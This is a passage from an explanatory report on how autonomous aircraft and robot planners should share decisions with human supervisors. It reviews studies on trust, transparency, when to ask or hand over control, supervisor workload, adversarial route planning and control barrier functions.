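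Shaw's account of performance is also inconsistent. Fewer enemies got through when the stakes were high, which Shaw calls superior performance. But the participants facing high stakes did not score significantly higher, and Shaw concludes that they may have relied on the software too little. The scoring rules may explain the difference. Destroying the more dangerous type of enemy in the software's zone earned 30 points if the participant did it and 50 if the software did. Participants who stepped in could therefore protect the airspace better without raising their score.

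### Does more transparency improve decisions?

Better-informed trust does not always lead to better decisions. In another of Shaw's experiments, 161 students supervised four drones that identified vehicles as friendly or enemy. For some students, one drone was right only 70% of the time and the other three were always right. Students who had no information about accuracy trusted all four drones about equally. Those who knew the accuracy rates and received feedback after each decision gave the faulty drone a lower trust rating, but Shaw found that they did not perform better.

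The 2024 study by Tatasciore and colleagues tested two kinds of disclosure separately. 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing between two uncrewed vehicles with advice from software that was right 75% of the time. Every student used both a simple display and one that also showed how the software had scored the vehicles. About half the students also saw each recommendation labeled with the software's confidence, either "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

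With the fuller display, people used the advice more accurately and made decisions faster. The confidence labels had no overall effect, although people rejected more advice, both wrong and correct, when the label was "somewhat". Such a change can leave the number of good decisions the same.

| Supervisor | Correct advice accepted, out of 75 | Wrong advice overridden, out of 25 | Good decisions, out of 100 |
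|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 69 | 10 | 79 |
| More suspicious of all advice | 62 | 17 | 79 |
| Better at telling good advice from bad | 71 | 15 | 86 |

In an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore and colleagues review, pilots who were shown an ice-detection system's confidence in its advice were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But many said they always rejected low-confidence advice. If there are only two options and such advice is still right six times out of ten, rejecting all of it is wrong more often than accepting all of it.

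Reasons probably help more than a label such as "highly confident" because people can check reasons against other information. The vehicle software sometimes overlooked a condition such as rain on a route. When it did, the fuller display had no rain symbol in the vehicle's score, and an attentive person could notice that the map showed rain.

But even reasons people can check do not reliably help. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) used a similar task and found that the fuller display made decisions faster but no more accurate. When they combined this study with their earlier ones, they found a gain in accuracy. In two of the earlier studies, the gain came more from accepting correct advice than from overriding wrong advice, and Bhaskara and colleagues found that people became worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice. The smaller gain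 in overriding wrong advice matters more for safety than the average gain in accuracy suggests.

Some studies of uncertainty displays are more encouraging. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), 100 people were visually shown the uncertainty of two machine-learning models and rated the more uncertain model less trustworthy. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) found that pedestrians trusted a self-driving vehicle more when it displayed its confidence, especially when that confidence was high. Both results concern attitudes. The pedestrians' extra trust would be justified only if the vehicle's confidence was well calibrated.

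*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes better evidence, from an experiment with a simulated delivery robot. Supervisors who received the robot's reports of its confidence completed more deliveries on average than other groups, but their trust rose only slightly. Confidence reports can help in some tasks, perhaps including deciding whether to send a robot.

More detail usually raises the trust people report, and reasons they can check sometimes improve their decisions. There is much less evidence that either helps supervisors catch a planner's mistakes, so the claim that more transparency improves performance is too broad.

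### Information overload and ways to reduce it

A supervisor of several vehicles has little time to read explanations of their decisions. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed videos of a four-drone search to 78 online workers and seven people with drone experience. In videos with two events at once, 64% of the workers understood both events with brief explanations, compared with 48% with detailed ones. This difference could easily be due to chance, because the workers were spread over five videos. But their comments support the idea of overload, and the most common complaint was that things happened too fast.

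Wrong explanations misled even some of the experienced participants. When a drone mistook an object for a person and began to track it, five of the seven believed that a person was there. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, but their study cannot show this because it had no videos without explanations for comparison.

One study proposes showing details only when a drone's confidence is low. This reduces clutter, but it also hides the details when a drone is confident and wrong. In one of the study's videos, a drone confidently reported mist that wasn't there, and only two of the seven experienced participants noticed the error.

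Detail on demand lets the supervisor choose when to see more information. In the 2025 study by Tatasciore and colleagues, people asked for the fuller display on 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult. Their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display. People can ask for help only when they realise they need it, and they may not realise it if the planner makes a mistake on a case that looks easy.

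Wang's second experiment also tested a display that changed its level of detail after each trust rating. Trust during the missions grew about as fast as with the most detailed display, though people gave lower ratings at the end. A more basic problem is that the method tries to increase trust whether or not the drone is trustworthy. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* tests a method with a more sensible aim. When a person's trust is inappropriate, they get a message to take their time and check the display carefully.

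Alerts can also draw attention to a change the supervisor would otherwise miss. Tatasciore and colleagues cite research in which alarms with an intermediate warning, such as "potentially too high", worked better than alarms with only two states. A risk-aware planner should alert the supervisor to changes in risk as well as to breaches of the bound. If a storm's movement raises the risk of a flight from 0.2% to 0.8%, an alarm set at Δ = 1% would not sound, although the risk has quadrupled. An earlier alert could show the old and new risk, mark the dangerous part of the path and name the new forecast as the cause.

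A risk figure that stays the same can also be a sign of trouble. If the aircraft loses its weather feed, the planner may keep displaying 0.2% while the storm moves closer. The display should show the age of the forecast next to the risk and alert the supervisor when the forecast is too old to support the estimate.

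## When the planner should act, ask, warn or hand over

Every few seconds during a flight, the planner updates the risk of the rest of the plan, compares it with the unused part of Δ, and works out how long it has before it must commit to a route. Then it continues, replans, asks a question, warns the supervisor or hands over the decision.

### Counting the time left

Suppose a storm's edge is 12 kilometres ahead of an aircraft flying at 50 metres per second, and the aircraft has to start its turn 3 kilometres before the edge. It will reach that point in 180 seconds. If the supervisor takes 40 seconds to read and answer a question, and the planner then takes 10 seconds to find a new route, the planner has to ask within

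180 − 40 − 10 = 130 seconds

If one answer in 20 takes longer than 100 seconds, the planner has to ask within 70 seconds to get 19 answers out of 20 in time. If it used the average answering time instead, many answers would come too late.

| What the planner finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The risk is within the bound and no better route is available | Continue |
| The risk is too high, but another route is within the bound and the planner has permission to take it | Replan |
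| The supervisor may have information that would change the route, and there is time to use it | Ask |
| The risk is within the bound but rising | Warn, and continue |
| No route is within the bound, or the choice needs a person's authority, and there is time for a decision | Hand over |
| The same, but with too little time | Start a safe fallback, such as a holding pattern, and then hand over |

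The last row matters because a late handover makes a person responsible without giving them a real chance to act. In *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, Hickert, Li and Wu (2021) account for the time a person needs to take control in their rule for driverless cars merging onto a highway. A remote supervisor takes control when the car and another vehicle could both reach the merge point within that time, even if neither is likely to. They use five to eight seconds, based on earlier research on how quickly people can safely take over a vehicle.

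A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared could cover 138 metres in five seconds and 256 metres in eight. Slower supervisors therefore have to take over earlier, so they will more often take over when no collision would have happened.

### When a question is worth asking

A question has a cost even if the supervisor answers it well. The aircraft may have to wait, and the supervisor has to stop doing something else. Asking pays only if

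average loss without the answer − average loss with it > cost of delay + cost of interruption

Suppose smoke may have closed a mountain pass on the route. Flying there and finding it closed would waste 20 minutes, while going around from the start would add 6. The supervisor can find out by radio whether the pass is open, but the aircraft would circle for one minute in the meantime. The operator considers the interruption as bad as another minute of flying, so asking is equivalent to a 2-minute delay.

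| Chance that the pass is closed | Average loss without asking | Average loss with a correct answer | Benefit of the answer | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 min (try the pass) | 0.3 min | 0.7 min | No |
| 20% | 4.0 min (try the pass) | 1.2 min | 2.8 min | Yes |
| 30% | 6.0 min (either route) | 1.8 min | 4.2 min | Yes |
| 50% | 6.0 min (go around) | 3.0 min | 3.0 min | Yes |
| 80% | 6.0 min (go around) | 4.8 min | 1.2 min | No |

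The answer is most useful at 30%, where the two routes are equally good. The planner is least certain about the pass at 50%, so a planner that asks whenever it is uncertain will ask some of the wrong questions.

If only 90% of the supervisor's answers are correct, the benefit at 20% falls from 2.8 minutes to about 2.0, which is barely enough to justify asking. This comparison applies only to routes within Δ. If no route is within that bound, the planner has to involve the supervisor, however inconvenient that is.

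### Fewer questions for a drone's operator

*Knowing When to Ask* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone planner that limits its questions in a similar way. An operator gives a spoken command, for example to fetch medicine from a box and take it to an injured person. A language model first identifies which object the operator means and, if several objects fit, asks which one. The planner then searches for routes and records which uncertain obstacles the drone would have to be able to pass on each one. It ignores obstacles that could not affect the choice of route.

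To decide what to ask about the other obstacles, the planner minimises

V(s) = λ₁ + k × λ₂ + the average cost of any further questions

Here, s is what the planner has established so far, k is the number of obstacles in the next question, λ₁ is the penalty for interrupting the operator and λ₂ is the penalty for checking each obstacle. Fang and colleagues set λ₁ at 10 and λ₂ at 1. Asking about two obstacles together carries a penalty of 12, while asking about one carries a penalty of 11 and a follow-up adds another 11. Separate questions have a lower expected penalty only if the chance of needing the follow-up is below 1 in 11.

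The researchers compared this planner with one that never asked and one that asked about every uncertainty. In 25 simulated scenarios, each run five times, the planner that never asked succeeded in 71% of the simple cases and 40% of the complex ones. The other two always succeeded, but the new planner asked 56.8% fewer questions than the one that asked about every uncertainty. The researchers then tried three commands with a real drone in an indoor space of 12 by 6 metres.

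| | Never asks | Asks about everything | Asks selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Questions per command | 0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Time | 8.8 s | 13.4 s | 11.8 s |

The paper's abstract reports that selective asking cut "interaction cost" by 51.9%. This figure is the drop in the number of questions, from 2.7 to 1.3, not in the cost that the formula calculates. The study did not measure the operators' workload. Its baseline, asking about everything, was also easy to beat. A comparison with a planner that skipped irrelevant obstacles but used a simpler rule to choose its questions would have shown how much the optimisation itself contributed.

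The planner also keeps asking questions until only one route is possible. It would interrupt the operator even if the two remaining routes differed in length by only a metre, because the formula has no term for how much the answer is worth. Adding such a term would let the drone take a slightly longer route without interrupting the operator.

### Inferring what a person intends

A planner can sometimes learn enough by watching. In a second part of their study, Fang and colleagues had a drone share tasks with a person driving a ground robot. The drone guessed the person's next task from their position and direction, joined in if the task needed both of them, and otherwise did something else. The pair finished 25.4% sooner than when the drone went to the nearest task.

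Researchers at MIT have developed a more general method for an executive, the software that carries out a plan by choosing and timing actions. *Watching and Acting Together* (Levine and Williams, 2018) introduces Pike, an executive that recognises a person's intentions and adapts to them in one process. Levine's *Ph.D Research* page explains how it works.

Pike starts with a team plan in which some choices belong to the robot and others to the person. It records which actions create conditions that later actions need. Suppose a drone can deliver supplies to a rescue crew on a roof or in a car park, and the car park plan needs a truck. If the crew sends the truck away, Pike can remove the car park from the crew's options, which amounts to recognising their intention. It can also remove the drone's matching option, which amounts to adapting to that intention.

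The same records provide early warning. If the plan reserves the roof at 10:00 for a landing at 10:30, and somebody parks equipment there at 10:10, the software can predict the failure 20 minutes ahead. A monitor that checked only the current action would find nothing wrong until the drone tried to land.

*Risk-bounded coordination of human-robot teams through concurrent intent recognition and adaptation* (Levine, 2019) adds probabilities to this approach. Its executive, RIKER, estimates how likely the person is to make each choice and keeps the team's chance of failure within Δ. It can ask a question to reduce its uncertainty, and it warns the person when failure is likely.

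A strict bound makes such a robot less useful. Freedman and colleagues (2020), in *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured this with

helpfulness = (cost for the person alone − cost for the team) ÷ cost for the person alone

In 2,100 simulated runs, RIKER helped a person make one of three equally likely breakfasts. It could act at once or wait to see what the person did. Helpfulness measures the reduction in steps, so it is 33% if a person alone needs nine steps to make a pie and the team needs six. Tightening Δ past about 50% lowered average helpfulness because the robot waited for better evidence.

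Those simulations ended as soon as the team failed and counted helpfulness only up to that point. Because they leave out the effort of recovering from a wrong guess, they favour the bolder settings. The people were also simulated, and we can learn little about aviation from a bound near 50%. Doing nothing is often the safest choice for an uncertain robot in a kitchen, but an aircraft keeps moving while its planner waits, so the planner has to count the added risk of waiting.

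Pike's reasoning can also go wrong if the robot misperceives what the person did. Saborío, Vinci and colleagues (2025) designed the planner in *Uncertainty-Resilient Active Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants* to allow for such errors, and report promising results on a physical robot.

### Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning

RIKER relies on the probabilities it assigns to the person's choices, and those may be wrong. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) presents Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning (RCIP), a method that uses past cases to decide when the robot should ask, without assuming that its confidence scores are accurate.

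The robot asks for help when the intentions that score above a threshold call for different actions. Intentions that lead to the same action count as one, so the robot doesn't ask whether the person meant "vegetables" or "produce" if both go in the same bin. If no action remains, the robot stops and the task fails.

The user limits how often the robot may miss the right action, and can also limit how often it asks. Lidard and colleagues tested 2,000 thresholds, each with five settings of the prediction model, on 400 past cases. They kept a combination only if the data gave strong evidence that it met the user's limits. Like conformal methods, this gives a guarantee for new cases of the same kind, here with 99% confidence. If the two limits are too strict, no combination passes.

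The guarantee on how often the robot asks questions is weaker in tasks with several steps, because a wrong action can lead to situations that the calibration did not cover. With limits of 15% for wrong actions and 30% for questions, the method guarantees only that the robot will ask in at most 45% of tasks.

The table compares RCIP with a robot that always follows its best guess and with KnowNo, an earlier method that sets no limit on questions.

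| Task | Success with no questions | Success with RCIP | Tasks in which RCIP asked | Tasks in which KnowNo asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars in narrow hallways (simulated) | 59% | 86% | 27% | 58% |
| Moving around a person at home (simulated) | 61% | 86% | 0% | 58% |
| Sorting household objects (real robot) | 58% | 76% | 87% | 98% |
| Sorting with two arms (real robot) | 40% | 75% | 85% | 93% |

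RCIP asked less often than KnowNo, with about the same success rate. The second row is odd because a robot that never asks is also following a single guess, so questions cannot explain why it succeeded in 86% of tasks rather than 61%. The gain must come from the adjusted prediction model or from how the study counted success. The hallway result is better evidence that asking helps.

On the real robots, RCIP kept wrong actions within its 25% limit mostly by asking nearly all the time. The guarantee assumes that people answer correctly and that the robot's list of possible intentions includes theirs. It does not cover faulty execution. In the two-armed task, the robot chose a correct plan 75% of the time but completed only 67% of the 30 tasks in which the researchers checked execution.

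RCIP asks whenever the likely intentions call for different actions, even if the wrong action would waste only a few seconds. It also doesn't consider whether the supervisor is idle or dealing with an emergency.

### Choosing the moment to ask

A design approach called the Reduced Autonomy Workspace deals with that second problem. It is meant for software that can tell in advance that it will reach the limit of its authority. In its designers' example, two airliners, SAS123 and KLM456, are on course to pass too close to each other. The most efficient solution is to turn SAS123 slightly to the right, but this would take it too near the next controller's airspace, and the software has no authority to ask that controller for an exception. It can turn SAS123 left without asking anyone, but that route is longer.

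The software times its questions using the deadline for acting and the earliest and latest times to ask. Suppose SAS123 has to turn left at 10:10 and the controller needs two minutes to decide. The latest time to ask is then 10:08, and the earliest might be 10:02, because before that the traffic forecast is too uncertain to justify a question. Between those times, the software looks for a moment when the controller is less busy. If the controller is talking to a pilot until 10:05, the question appears after that. If no suitable moment comes, the software turns the aircraft without asking.

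The wording of a message also affects how much the controller has to work out. A good message might read, "SAS123 can take a shorter route if the next sector agrees. No other traffic is affected." The controller can decide from this without checking each aircraft's path, whereas a message full of headings and distances would force the controller to reconstruct the problem.

An unanswered question makes the flight longer but no less safe, because the software already has a safe alternative. The approach therefore suits only non-critical decisions, and urgent dangers still need alarms. The software must also measure how busy the controller is, perhaps by tracking eye movements, and a wrong estimate would again lead to badly timed interruptions. The designers analysed a scripted simulation of software that does not yet exist. No controllers tried it, so its effect on their performance is unknown.

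### Attention as a limited resource

One supervisor's attention has to cover every vehicle. Researchers call the time a robot can work acceptably without a person its neglect tolerance, and the number of robots one person can handle the fan-out. If each of N vehicles needs s seconds of attention every T seconds, the share of the supervisor's time that they occupy is

u = N × s ÷ T

Three vehicles that each need 60 seconds of attention every 6 minutes occupy half the supervisor's time, and five occupy 83%. Better risk estimates could prevent unnecessary requests. If that lengthened the interval to 9 minutes, five vehicles would occupy 56% of the supervisor's time.

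These averages say nothing about when the requests arrive. Five requests spaced evenly over six minutes would never overlap. If requests come at random times and each takes exactly 60 seconds, the average wait before the supervisor can start on one is

s × u ÷ (2 × (1 − u))

| Vehicles and interval | Supervisor's time occupied | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 vehicles, 6 minutes | 50% | 30 seconds |
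| 5 vehicles, 6 minutes | 83% | 150 seconds |
| 5 vehicles, 9 minutes | 56% | 38 seconds |

Going from three vehicles to five makes the average wait five times as long. In the storm example, where the planner had to ask within 130 seconds, a wait of 150 seconds would make asking pointless. The planner should therefore add the expected wait to the supervisor's answering time and switch to its fallback earlier when other vehicles are in the queue.

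When the supervisor is already busy, small extra demands can make waits much longer. If switching between vehicles adds 10 seconds to each request, five vehicles that each send a request every 6 minutes occupy 97% of the supervisor's time, and the average wait rises to about 20 minutes.

Requests are also most likely to arrive together when they matter most. If one storm affects all five aircraft at once, the last one waits four minutes, even if the supervisor was idle for the previous hour. Planners that share a supervisor could combine these requests into one question, such as whether to send the whole fleet home.

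Sharing vehicles among several supervisors also helps, and Hickert and colleagues derive a formula for the chance that too few supervisors are free. Suppose, for example, that each vehicle needs attention a sixth of the time, independently of the others. If one supervisor has three vehicles, two or more will need attention at once 7.4% of the time. If ten supervisors share 30 vehicles, more than ten will need attention at once only 0.7% of the time. However, the supervisor who responds may know nothing about that vehicle and need longer to understand the problem.

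Hickert and colleagues conclude that preventing the need for supervision helps more than adding supervisors. In their calculations, cars that made room for each other needed orders of magnitude less supervision.

### NASA's firefighting assistant

In a 2024 NASA simulation, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues tested whether an assistant could help one person supervise several aircraft (*Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*). Ten certified drone pilots each supervised four simulated drones that were mapping a wildfire. Every pilot flew two 15-minute missions with the assistant and two without it. In one type of mission, a drone's battery began to drain too fast, and in the other, visibility dropped for all four drones.

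The assistant displayed a mission risk score from 0 to 100 and sent a message whenever the score changed. When the score reached 50, the assistant also recommended an action, such as returning to base, and pilots could ask why. The researchers had scripted the score to rise as each problem developed, so it was not a probability.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who acted on the battery fault | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
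| Pilots who acted on the poor visibility | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average time to act, battery fault | 78 seconds | 43 seconds |
| Average time to act, poor visibility | 67 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Workload rating | 22.4 | 20.9 |
| Situation awareness rating, out of 46 | 27.4 | 27.3 |
| Trust rating, out of 5 | 4.33 | 4.55 |

The average times exclude pilots who never acted, and the assisted average for the battery fault covers only five of the ten pilots who acted.

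Dulchinos and colleagues report no significant differences in workload, situation awareness, trust or objective performance, but their data do show a significant difference in how pilots handled the battery fault. Eight pilots acted on the fault only when they had the assistant, and none acted only without it (p = 0.008 on a standard test for paired results). The difference for poor visibility is less certain (p = 0.06).

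The ratings are less informative. Pilots found even the harder missions easy, so there was little workload for the assistant to reduce. They also rated their situation awareness about the same with and without the assistant. Most of them had missed the battery fault without it, but they could not report a lapse they hadn't noticed.

The assistant's warnings were always right, and all but one pilot followed its recommendations in both missions. The experiment shows that a correct warning with a ready-made response gets people to act. It gives no evidence about false alarms or missed faults, and it cannot separate the effect of the risk score from that of the recommendation.

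### Do fewer interruptions leave supervisors unprepared?

Idris and colleagues warn that a supervisor who hears from the planner only when something is wrong may have lost track of the mission by then. Dulchinos and colleagues suggest that pilots using their assistant may pay less attention to batteries and visibility because the software monitors both, but that its warnings draw pilots' attention to trouble.

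Without the assistant, the pilots had to monitor everything themselves, yet eight of the ten did nothing about the battery fault. This is evidence against keeping supervisors busy as a remedy. However, the more serious part of the objection concerns people's skills after months of quiet supervision, which 15-minute missions cannot test.

Routine questions are also poor practice for rare emergencies. With five vehicles, increasing the time between requests from each vehicle from 6 minutes to 9 cuts requests from 50 an hour to 33. If the 17 lost requests are mostly simple confirmations, the supervisor loses some contact with the vehicles but hardly any experience of engine failures or lost communications. Simulator training can provide that experience without delaying a real flight.

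A planner could also help the supervisor stay in touch with the vehicles. In Marquez and Cummings's lunar experiment, people understood a route better when they had worked on it themselves. During quiet periods, the planner could ask the supervisor to review a vehicle's route or predict its next problem, and drop the task if another vehicle needed help.

This works only if the supervisor still has quiet periods, but an operator could use the time saved to add vehicles. With seven vehicles at 9-minute intervals, the supervisor is busy 78% of the time and the average wait is 105 seconds, nearly three times as long as with five. The supervisor would also have less time to keep track of each vehicle, so the fleet could be less safe in an emergency even though every planner asked fewer questions.

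## Military operations: planning against an adversary

Unlike a storm, an enemy missile crew might react when an aircraft changes course. A planner's failure probabilities usually come from past records, and an opponent who studies the planner's typical behavior can make those records misleading.

Suppose a supply drone can reach a base by a northern or a southern route, and the enemy has one mobile missile launcher. If the drone and the launcher are on the same route, the enemy shoots the drone down 30% of the time in the north, where there is little cover, and 10% of the time in the south. The launcher spent 90 of the past 100 days in the south and the other 10 in the north.

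| How the planner chooses | Risk per flight if the enemy keeps its old habits | Highest risk if the enemy responds |
|---|---|---|
| Always north | 3% | 30% |
| Always south | 9% | 10% |
| North on a random quarter of flights, otherwise south | 7.5% | 7.5% |

With a risk bound of 5%, a planner that relies on the records will choose the northern route and display a risk of 3%. Once the enemy notices and moves the launcher, the real risk is ten times higher. No way of choosing routes can guarantee a risk below 7.5% against an enemy who responds, so the planner should report that no plan meets the bound.

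The random mix gives the best guarantee but is hard to explain to a supervisor. On a map of past attacks, the southern route looks three times as dangerous as the northern one, yet the planner chooses it for three flights in four. A supervisor who keeps overriding the planner and sending drones north would recreate the pattern that the enemy can exploit. But if the enemy can't see which routes the drones take, the mix accepts a 7.5% risk when 3% was available. Somebody has to judge how much the enemy can observe and how fast it can react, and old flight records provide little evidence about either.

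A good calibration record doesn't solve this problem. The planner's 3% estimate may have been accurate for months, until the enemy changed its behaviour. Conformal guarantees fail for the same reason, because they also rest on past cases.

### Deception and lost contact

Ordinary sensor errors partly cancel out when several sensors observe the same thing, but deception can make all the sensors wrong at once. If three independent reports are each wrong 10% of the time, all three will be wrong only 0.1% of the time. If they depend on the same false assumption, all three could be wrong as much as 10% of the time.

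In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes how agreement between sources misled him as a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. Ramos argues that weapons that fire without human authorisation may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close ground combat, where fighters hide among civilians and people have to infer intent. His case supports only part of this argument, because a human made the mistake with good information. He accepts that software flagging contradictions might have helped.

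Jamming prevents the planner from getting decisions from its human supervisor during a mission. A former Pentagon official writes in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* that electronic warfare in Ukraine showed the need for AI-enabled weapons, because it can disrupt remotely piloted ones. The supervisor therefore has to decide before launch what the planner may do if contact is lost, such as return, hold or continue within a set area and time.

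Approval given before launch can go out of date. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a commander who sends a drone swarm to attack a particular tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. At 30 km/h, each could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its old position, an area of about 314 square kilometres. It is unclear whether the commander's approval covers a search for individual tanks over that area, which may also contain other vehicles and civilians.

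### Risks that have no common unit

On a military mission, the planner may have to consider danger to friendly forces, failure of the mission and harm to civilians. The made-up plans below are three ways to attack a weapons store.

| Plan | Chance of losing the aircrew | Chance that the mission fails | Chance of killing civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack now from high altitude | 0.1% | 10% | 4% |
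| Fly low for a closer look first | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Wait until night | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% |

Adding up the risks in each row treats a failed mission as being as bad as dead civilians. By that measure, the low flight is best, with a total of 12%. Compared with the high attack, it adds 0.9 percentage points of risk to the crew and removes 3 points of risk to civilians. It is therefore the better of the two if killing civilians counts as more than 0.3 times as bad as losing the crew. A planner can calculate that threshold but can't tell from any flight data whether the true weight is above or below it.

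Setting separate bounds on the risks to crew and civilians avoids adding the two together, but the person who sets the bounds still decides how much danger a crew should accept to protect civilians. The law of war limits that decision by forbidding attacks aimed at civilians, whatever the military gain. Commanders still have to choose within the law, and a planner that displays one combined score hides their choice in the weights used to calculate it.

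### A safety rule without a probability

Some systems avoid estimating risk and enforce a rule instead, such as "never enter the range of an enemy ship's weapons". A control barrier function is a way to do this. It starts with a measure of how far the aircraft is from breaking the rule:

h = distance to the ship − range of its weapons

The aircraft obeys the rule as long as h is zero or more. The method then limits how quickly h may fall:

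rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α(h) is zero at the boundary and increases with distance from it, so the aircraft may approach quickly when far away but only slowly when near. Suppose α(h) is 0.05 × h per second, the ship is stationary and the aircraft flies at 100 metres per second.

| Distance outside weapons range (h) | Fastest allowed approach | Smallest allowed angle between heading and ship |
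|---|---|---|
| 4 km | 200 m/s | 0° (it may fly straight at the ship) |
| 2 km | 100 m/s | 0° |
| 1 km | 50 m/s | 60° |
| 0.5 km | 25 m/s | 76° |
| 0 km | 0 m/s | 90° (it may only fly along the edge or away) |

An aircraft that starts outside the range and always stays within these limits never enters it. To apply them, the software takes the control input that the autopilot wanted, û, and finds the closest permitted input, u:

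minimise ‖u − û‖², subject to the limit on h for every enemy ship

It therefore leaves the flight alone until a limit applies, and then changes the controls as little as possible.

None of these formulas contains a probability. A chance constraint permits some failures, up to Δ, while a barrier function of this kind permits none, provided that its assumptions hold. The aircraft has to respond as the model predicts, the software needs the right positions and weapon ranges, and a permitted input has to exist. The method gives no estimate of how likely these assumptions are to fail. (Other versions of the method do include probabilities.)

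Setting the size of the forbidden zone means deciding how much risk to accept. If analysts estimate a missile's range at 10 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 1 kilometre, a zone with a 10-kilometre radius will be too small half the time. A radius of 12.3 kilometres reduces that chance to 1%. Even that zone could be too small if the enemy has hidden a longer-range missile.

### An automated pilot among enemy ships

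In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024) tested this method at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Their 28 participants, aged 19 to 35, played intelligence analysts in a flight simulator. They had to identify armed enemy ships among fishing and cargo vessels while an automated pilot flew the aircraft. Flying within range of an enemy ship's weapons damaged the aircraft.

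The first automated pilot, Waypoint, followed a fixed search pattern. The participant could send it to a different point at any time and was responsible for keeping it away from enemy ships. The second, Collision Avoidance, also accepted waypoints from the participant but used a path-finding algorithm and control barrier functions to avoid the weapons by itself. The researchers compared the two under low and high task loads, with more and faster ships in the high-load condition.

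They combined damage D and mission time T into one score, where 1 is best:

score = (2 − D ÷ Dmax − T ÷ Tmax) ÷ 2

Dmax and Tmax are the highest damage and the longest mission time for any participant. The formula treats these two as equally bad, which is itself a value judgement. Agbeyibor and colleagues note that time might matter more than damage when the aircraft is uncrewed.

| | Waypoint | Collision Avoidance |
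|---|---|---|
| Damage, low task load | Negligible | Negligible |
| Damage, high task load | Higher | Low, apart from some failures |
| Mission time | Shorter | Longer |
| Spread of scores (middle half of participants), low task load | 0.083 | 0.069 |
| Spread of scores (middle half of participants), high task load | 0.163 | 0.057 |
| Passed the situation awareness question, high task load | 70.3% | 44.4% |

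When task load was high, Collision Avoidance reduced damage enough to outweigh the longer missions. Scores also varied much less from person to person. Agbeyibor and colleagues suggest that this would guarantee a minimum standard even from the least skilled operator.

The results do not support that guarantee, because the measure of spread ignores the best and worst quarters of the scores, and the worst cases were severe. When weapon zones overlapped or ships closed in from several sides, the software sometimes found no permitted input. It then kept flying the aircraft towards the enemy without warning the participant, and the aircraft took damage unless the participant noticed and steered it away. The high-load trials with Collision Avoidance produced ten extreme damage scores, five of them so high that the researchers left them off their chart.

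Agbeyibor and colleagues attribute this damage to overreliance on the automation, but the design seems at least as much to blame. Software can easily detect that its calculation has returned no answer, and could then sound an alarm and turn towards the least dangerous gap. Instead, the participants had to spot a rare failure in a system that usually worked, while they were busy classifying ships.

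The fall in situation awareness from 70.3% to 44.4% is uncertain because people answered different questions in the two conditions. The paper's example question for Waypoint at high load was how many red targets had appeared, and its example for Collision Avoidance was which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships. The second question may have been harder. At low load, awareness was about the same with both automated pilots. Eye tracking also showed no significant difference between the two pilots in how long people looked at the control station, so any loss of awareness did not come from looking away.

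The researchers varied task load by changing the ships but did not measure workload. Several participants said that Collision Avoidance let them concentrate on classifying ships, which is only indirect evidence of lower workload.

In interviews, most participants said that in real life they would trust the automated pilot with general navigation but would hesitate to rely on it close to enemy ships. They liked its contribution to the mission, but most found it uncooperative and uncomfortable to work with. Many complained that it turned slowly. The display drew straight lines to each waypoint while the aircraft flew wide curves, so a normal turn could look as if the aircraft was not following the command. Showing the curved path on the display would fix this problem.

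People who saw the software fail said they trusted it less afterwards. Agbeyibor and colleagues call this appropriate calibration, but they gave the questionnaire only once, after the last flight, so their data could not show how far trust had fallen or whether it had settled at the right level.

The simulated enemy was also easier to plan against than a real one. The ships moved unpredictably, but the zones the software avoided were the same ones that caused damage. A real opponent could switch off its radar to hide a launcher. If an aircraft always turned away from threats, the opponent could also use decoys to steer it towards a hidden one.

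### Taking control for a few seconds

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began installing on F-16 fighters in 2014, also enforces a rule. It continually predicts the path the jet would follow in an emergency recovery and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the jet is about to run out of room to recover, the system rolls it upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. During a 2016 training flight in Arizona, it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a hard turn.

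The system's timing makes it acceptable to pilots. A jet diving at 250 metres per second at an angle of 30° loses 125 metres of height every second. If it takes one second to roll upright and then pulls up at five times the force of gravity, it needs about 340 metres of height to level off. The software can therefore wait until less than three seconds before impact. A pilot who needs six seconds to respond to a warning would have to receive it 750 metres higher, where a skilled pilot may be diving on purpose.

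The designers ranked avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way above preventing a crash. Pilots might switch off a safety system that kept interrupting them, and it could not prevent crashes while it was off. Pilots can also override a recovery.

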